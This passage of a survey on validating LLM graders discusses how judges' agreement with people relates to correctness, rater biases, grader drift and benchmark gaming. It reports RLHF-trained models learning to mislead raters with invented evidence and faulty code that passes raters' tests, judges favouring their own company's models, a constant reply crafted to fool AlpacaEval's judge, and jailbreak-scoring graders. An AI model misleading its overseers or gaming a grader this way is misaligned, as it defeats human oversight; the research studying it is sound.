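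Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by agreement with people on MT-Bench, but 20th by kappa on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 ranks 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Someone choosing between the two by agreement with people would pick Llama, which makes more than twice as many mistakes about correctness. Across all 21 judges, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.50, so agreement with people is a useful but weak guide to correctness. Small changes in the scores could also reorder the MT-Bench ranking, because neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. The two tests also use different questions, and many of MT-Bench's have no single right answer.

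Later tests cover other kinds of correctness. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes ContextualJudgeBench (2025), in which judges assess answers against documents supplied with the question.

### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Tan and colleagues also had the judges solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. A model's accuracy as a solver was usually close to its accuracy as a judge (54.6% and 56.6% for GPT-4o). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems and judged only 64% of the answer pairs for them correctly, and GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it.

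Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this link in more detail in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models each answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer against the correct solution. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

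Five of the models then served as judges. In one task they saw a right and a wrong answer and had to pick the right one. These are kappas with the experts, depending on whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
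| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

When GPT-4o had an expert's solution to compare against, it marked the questions it had got wrong almost as well as the others. So although questions that a model gets wrong may be harder to mark, that can't be the main reason for the low scores in the "no reference" column.

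The table also shows how a search can select a bad setting. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raises agreement on questions it can answer and lowers agreement on questions it can't. If the rated sample is mostly questions it can answer, the search will select this setting, and the judge will then do worse on the questions it can't answer, where marking matters most.

A reference answer has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answer and 0.69 with the expert's. It fell to 0.21 with a subtly wrong reference and was 0.50 with an irrelevant one from another question. Wrong references are a real risk, as Krumdick and colleagues found when they checked the 40 answers that GPT-4 had supplied for the MT-Bench questions and 15 had a wrong result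 or invalid reasoning. Anyone with a few hours of expert time could therefore use it to check references before collecting more ratings.

Judges don't always follow the reference answer, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped reference answers and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. This can compensate for a wrong reference, but it leads to grading errors when the judge is mistaken.

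References are also less useful when many answers are acceptable. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs. Part of the gain was mechanical, because a correct answer repeated the reference. With a reference summary, a judge in the same study flagged more correct sentences in other summaries as errors, though the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

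Adding more judges is a poor substitute for a known answer, because judges can share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that one grader made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these mistakes may actually be errors in the benchmark's labels, which would also make all four graders look wrong together.

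### Confident wording

Human raters have blind spots too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious, or gave no direction about tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text, and they could look up facts online. The researchers checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, these are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error:

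| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which had the most by the researchers' count. The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 texts each, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to about two texts. The researchers also acknowledge that their marking was not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain.

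If these rates held for a whole sample of authoritative texts, a grader that found exactly the errors the researchers found could agree with the crowdworkers on at most 78% of the texts, while a grader that passed every text would agree on 98%. Kappa would reveal the second grader's failure, but not the failure of a grader that caught only the errors crowdworkers notice.

Inattention does not explain the result. To check attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text written for a different request, and the crowdworkers rated it below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these texts as less factual, although a text's accuracy doesn't depend on the request. Their general impression of quality had apparently influenced how they judged the facts.

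Overall ratings may hide factual errors even more. A separate group scored texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect human ratings, train a grader called a reward model to imitate them, and train the language model to score well with that grader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who rate the results.

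One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters usually tried a couple of simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

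The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer was produced before or after the training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
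| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. With the specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests.

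The programming task also includes a flawed grader that agrees with people better than a correct one does. The two easy tests correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts, while the full set of tests, an average of 34 per program, correlated at 0.49. Two students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. Selecting a grader by agreement would therefore favour the two easy tests, which miss many of the faults that the students miss.

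The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under tight time limits. People with an hour per program would catch more errors. But many rating tasks also pay by the item, and today's models produce longer and harder work than these did.

### Expectations

Ratings can also depend on what people have heard about a model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, assigned 162 people to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page described the model accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Each person then used the model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

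Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed by 0.43 standard deviations. Both gaps narrowed after three tasks but did not close.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used (a standardised effect of 0.44), while the description had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.28). Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, with effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two opinion scales. The quality of the work did not predict that change (−0.01 and 0.11).

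The evidence that quality had no effect is weaker than the evidence that expectations had one. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about the same as the raters' correlation with each other. Scores this noisy would hide a modest effect of quality. Also, asking people whether a model met their expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it has risen.

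Morabito and colleagues argue that the problem extends to public leaderboards based on user preferences. It applies most directly when raters know which model they are using, as in a satisfaction survey inside a product. Models on Chatbot Arena are anonymous, so expectations can affect a vote only if the user recognises a model by its style. A company that tunes a judge to its own users' ratings can also hide which model they are rating.

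### Which biases tuning imports

Choosing settings by agreement tends to remove biases that only the judge has and preserve those that people share. Position bias is usually specific to the judge. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when re-tested, so repeating the test would not have revealed their bias.

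If people see the answers in random order, the winning answer is equally likely to be first or second, so favouring the first doesn't improve a judge's agreement with them. This fits the order-swap check by Salinas and colleagues, in which the judges that agreed best with people also reversed their verdicts least. Part of that link is automatic, since two opposite verdicts can't both match the human vote, but selecting for agreement at least did not make position bias worse.

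If the judge sees each pair of answers in the same order as the voter did, and both tend to favour the first answer, this shared bias inflates their agreement. Showing the judge each pair in both orders avoids this.

A judge's preference for its own answers should also lower its agreement with people, who have no reason to share it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to mark a wrong answer correct if they had written it, and that giving them an expert's reference answer narrowed the gap.

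People often prefer longer answers, so a judge can raise its agreement with them by rewarding length. In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings rose with length until the texts became repetitive. In one set of human comparisons that Salinas and colleagues used, always choosing the longer answer matched the human judgement 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

Current judges may reward length less than earlier ones did. Norman and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict, for all 21 judges. But they used only one prompt and did not hold the quality of the answers constant, so something else could have offset a preference for length. They also don't report the same correlation for the human votes, so nobody can tell whether length affects the judges less than it affects people, or whether it made little difference in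 this sample.

A preference for confident wording is probably the most harmful of these biases to import, because confident wording hides factual errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human ratings inevitably inherit the raters' biases. A judge that is only prompted does not inevitably inherit them, because a search over settings can import a bias only if some settings have more of it than others. A search over many prompts probably includes some that do. A direct test is to rewrite some answers in a more confident tone without changing their content, and check whether the judge's verdicts on their factual accuracy change.

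### When human judgement is the standard

The usual reply is that many graders are meant only to agree with people, which is correct for tone, humour, enjoyment and ease of reading, as it was for loudness and colour. If readers of a story prefer confident prose, a judge of style should prefer it too. A test like JudgeBench would be a bad way to choose such a judge, and Llama 3.3 70B may be a slightly better choice than MiniMax M2.7, based on MT-Bench votes.

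The reply doesn't work for factual accuracy, working code, valid reasoning or sound medical advice, because people's ratings are only evidence about these qualities. The same feature can therefore be a legitimate part of one rating and an error in another. For example, a confident tone can rightly raise a rating of how pleasant a text is to read, but it shouldn't raise a rating of whether the facts are true.

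Helpfulness includes both how helpful an answer feels and whether it is correct. Users are the authority on the first, but they can approve a program that doesn't work or like tax advice that is wrong. In Morabito and colleagues' study, a flattering description improved people's opinion of the model without detectably improving their work. A company that wants satisfied users could tune its judge to those opinions, but one that wants users to succeed needs to tune it to the quality of their work.

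Even in matters of taste, some influences on a rating have nothing to do with the item. Few people would defend preferring a joke because it came first or because a famous model wrote it. Randomizing the order and hiding the models' names removes these influences without treating anyone's taste as wrong.

Tan and colleagues hold that an answer should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then suit people's preferences in style. Under this order, "Barcelona" is a better answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" than "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. Someone who accepts this order can choose evaluator settings by first discarding those that do badly on pairs with a known right answer, then comparing the rest by their agreement with people on pairs in which both answers are correct. The order suits technical questions better than requests for poems, which may not have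 right or wrong answers.

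## Graders in use: benchmarks, leaderboards and safety evaluations

Anyone who reads a benchmark's results relies on a grader that somebody else chose. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a chatbot's reply meets criteria written by physicians. When OpenAI compared these judgements with physicians' own, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 on *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

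*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B and repeated the check. OpenAI's collection contains 29,511 judgements from 3,671 conversations, each labelled by two to five physicians. Gemma scored 0.698 against individual physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The comparison is fair because both scores compare one rater with another. A judge giving random verdicts in the right proportions would score 0.50, so the human standard is not high.

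The two judges agree with physicians about equally well, but they give different scores. Gemma's score for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions, and 6.4 points lower on the criteria that several physicians had agreed on. Because these differences run in opposite directions, no single correction could remove them. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has scored them all, and doesn't compare its results with published ones.

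### Professional work

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in the relevant occupation compare unlabelled work by a model and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour to grade, and testing one model took nearly 2,000 comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks.

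To reduce this cost, they also trained a judge based on GPT-5. A verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict H and a judge's verdict A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The judge's average agreement with an expert was 65.7%, and two experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. This five-point gap is more important than its size suggests, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% under this formula. The judge scored 15.7 points above 50%, and the experts scored 20.8 points above it.

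Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because their work was easy to tell apart from a professional's. Chance agreement is also higher for weak models, because a judge that always prefers the professional's work will usually agree with the experts about them. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with the same distance, |H − A|, could have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the verdicts are ordered scores, but Krippendorff's alpha works with ordered scores.

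The judge agreed less with experts when it graded the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers. For a leaderboard, a bias towards one company's models is more serious than the average gap of five points, because it does not cancel out over many tasks.

The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge often failed on them or was likely to grade them unreliably. For example, the judge had no internet access and could run only Python programs. The 65.7% agreement with human graders therefore applies only to tasks that suit the judge. They also measured it on the set of tasks for which they trained the judge, and they don't mention a held-out set when describing the judge. They call the judge experimental and still recommend using human experts.

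### Harmful replies and unwanted behaviour

Some safety tests measure how often a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, produces a harmful answer. Many early graders counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was vague or useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a judge also rate how specific and how convincing each reply was, from 1 to 5:

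score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that complies but rates only 1 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores 0.25, though an older grader might have counted it as a complete success. Comparison with human ratings showed that the older graders had overstated how effective jailbreaks were.

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trained an open model to judge whether a reply contains the harmful behaviour requested. This judge stays the same, unlike a commercial model, which a company can change at any time. The researchers also tested graders on cases with known answers, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, and harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request. Such cases may be so rare in an ordinary sample that a grader can get them wrong with little effect on its percent agreement.

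Anthropic's Bloom (2025) generates test conversations to measure how often a model shows a behaviour such as flattering the user, and a judge scores each one. Anthropic compared 11 candidate judges with human labels on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With so few conversations, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The 0.86 is also the highest of 11 results on the same conversations, so it is probably somewhat too high.

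### Proposals for safety research

The graders discussed so far came close to people or at least clearly beat chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and most did no better than guessing. A judge that was good at this task might take over some of the feedback that researchers now give one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair:

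| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It seems to have helped only when the researchers were confident afterwards, but the numbers are too small to be sure. This design is better than SummEval's second round, in which experts saw one another's scores, because conforming to a partner's view does not by itself increase agreement with the other pair.

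The researchers' discussions also showed why they had disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how the research would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

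The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled by a researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched these labels 77% of the time, but a judge could match them more often. If the labels and the other researchers' scores had independent errors at the same rate, each would be right on about 87% of pairs, so a perfect judge would match the labels about 87% of the time.

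Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of 19 models, at 60% on 92 pairs of proposals. The other 18 scored within two standard deviations of chance. The standard error for 92 pairs is 5.2 points, so if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable's result was more than luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and the same increase in reasoning raised it from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. None of the other models tested with different amounts of reasoning improved in both formats.

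One setting that clearly mattered was whether judges saw the question each proposal answered. Judges focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals that answered the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the final benchmark because the models' explanations showed them using shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. If they had chosen the settings with the highest agreement, they could have kept the examples for some models, along with a shortcut that would be useless for predicting anyone else's judgement.

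Research judgement is difficult to grade in other fields too. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), leading models averaged 31% accuracy on pitches for management research, compared with 42% for panels of journal editors. The panels have an advantage over a single model because they pool several editors' judgements.

### Behavioural traits

Averaging can make a judge useful even when its individual scores are poor, as the study of five behavioural traits in 25 language models shows. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 2,500 replies, and no judge scored a model from its own company. A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of those replies.

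The correlations between judges and people, 0.14 to 0.60 for single replies, rose to between 0.38 and 0.78 after averaging by model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also estimates the reliability of the human averages, which sets the ceiling:

| Trait | Judges and people, averaged by model | Reliability of human averages | Ceiling | Two judges, single replies |
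|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Boldness | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Deference | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The judges' ratings of guardedness and verbosity correlate with human ratings almost as well as the noise in the human ratings allows, so the modest correlation of 0.53 for verbosity mostly reflects that noise. The judges fall well short of this limit for deference. They also disagreed with one another about deference, perhaps because it is unclear when following a user's lead counts as deferring. A better definition of deference would probably help more than a search over prompts.

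These figures are rough. With only 25 models, the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from −0.02 to 0.67. The researcher chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise correlations above what a random sample would give.

The same data show how rater error can make a judge look biased. Judges' verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, and the study treats this as evidence that the judges give too much weight to length. But human ratings with a reliability of 0.31 cannot have a correlation much above 0.56 with any other measure. Dividing 0.44 by this maximum gives a corrected human figure of 0.79, so most of the difference could be due to rater error.

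### When the graded systems improve

GenEval tests whether a text-to-image model draws what the user asked for, such as the right number of objects in the right colours. Its automatic grader agreed well with people when the benchmark appeared. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the original GenEval's scores for current models were off by as much as 17.7%, a problem they call *benchmark drift*. A large human study confirmed that GenEval had been *saturated* for some time, meaning that the best models had little room left to improve on it.

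A grader can drift like this without becoming worse at its task. Suppose that it always accepts 85% of correct pictures and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones:

| Pictures that are correct | Grader's score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 70% | 62.5% | −7.5 points |
| 95% | 81% | −14 points |

For the weak model, the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out, so a check against human ratings would show no bias in the average. As models improve, the grader has fewer incorrect pictures to accept by mistake, and the correct pictures it rejects pull the score down. New models may also produce pictures in styles that the grader handles badly, which would change its error rates.

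A benchmark's prompts have to be hard for current image models but easy for the grader to check. Kamath and colleagues argue that a fixed grader will stop meeting this condition as the models improve. Users can address this by having people rate a new sample of images from each generation of models, even if the benchmark and the grader haven't changed.

A newer image judge also makes more mistakes than people do. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared a Gemini model with the consensus of human annotators on 1,200 items, each asking whether a picture met one requirement of the prompt. Gemini disagreed with the consensus on 168 items, so it agreed on 86%. In the matched human baseline, one annotator agreed with the consensus of the others on 94.8%.

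Just over half of Gemini's disagreements involved combinations of features or relations between objects, and another 21% involved borderline visual evidence. If future image models differ mainly in how well they handle complicated scenes, Gemini's accuracy on those scenes will matter more than its overall accuracy. *UniGenBench++* found that judges from different families ranked the current models consistently.

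### Replies made to please the grader

Agreement with people can also collapse because developers learn what a grader rewards. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested an extreme case on AlpacaEval with a "model" that gave the same reply to every instruction. Any human reader would have rejected the reply, which answered nothing, but they had written it to confuse the judge, and it won 86.5% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length.

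The judge's high correlation with Chatbot Arena could not have revealed this, because it was measured on chatbots' real attempts to answer the question. No sample of those attempts, however large, would have contained a reply like this one. A held-out set drawn from the same chatbots would also lack such replies.

A person who reads the replies can easily confirm deliberate cheating, but gradual fitting is harder to notice. When developers repeatedly keep the highest-scoring version, they select for the judge's mistakes mixed in with real improvements. The translation systems trained on COMET-22 and similar metrics gained higher scores in this way, though their translations still made sense.

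Leaderboard organisers can limit both problems by adding control entries that give constant or irrelevant replies, and checking that they score near the bottom. They can also have people read a sample of the top-ranked system's replies, since that system is the most likely to have benefited from the grader's errors. Keeping the grader's prompt secret helps less, because developers can still learn from the scores.

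### How often researchers check their graders

Many papers have reported automatic scores without collecting human ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reviewed 37 papers on generating images from text, published at three large computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 17 relied entirely on automatic measures, although earlier work had found that such measures did not consistently match human perception.

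The human evaluations were also hard to compare. Eighteen papers asked people about the overall quality of the pictures and 14 asked how well the pictures matched the text. Many used fewer than 100 pictures per model. With 100 pictures, the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is five points, so two models would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant. Researchers often published their models' code but less often the form they showed raters, so others could not repeat the evaluation exactly.

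The review predates the wide use of language-model judges. A paper that skips human evaluation may be using a grader that somebody else has validated, but earlier validation does not guarantee correct scores. GenEval's original validation was sound, and later users still got wrong scores.

Rao and Callison-Burch's survey found that papers reporting a language-model judge's agreement with people measure it in different ways. These differences can change the result considerably. In calculating GDPval's 65.7% agreement, for instance, Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when only the judge or only the human called a tie, and left out comparisons for which the judge returned no valid score. Readers can allow for these choices only because the formula and exclusions were published. Patwardhan and colleagues do not say how many versions of the judge they tried, which a reader would need to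 know to estimate how much of the agreement was luck.
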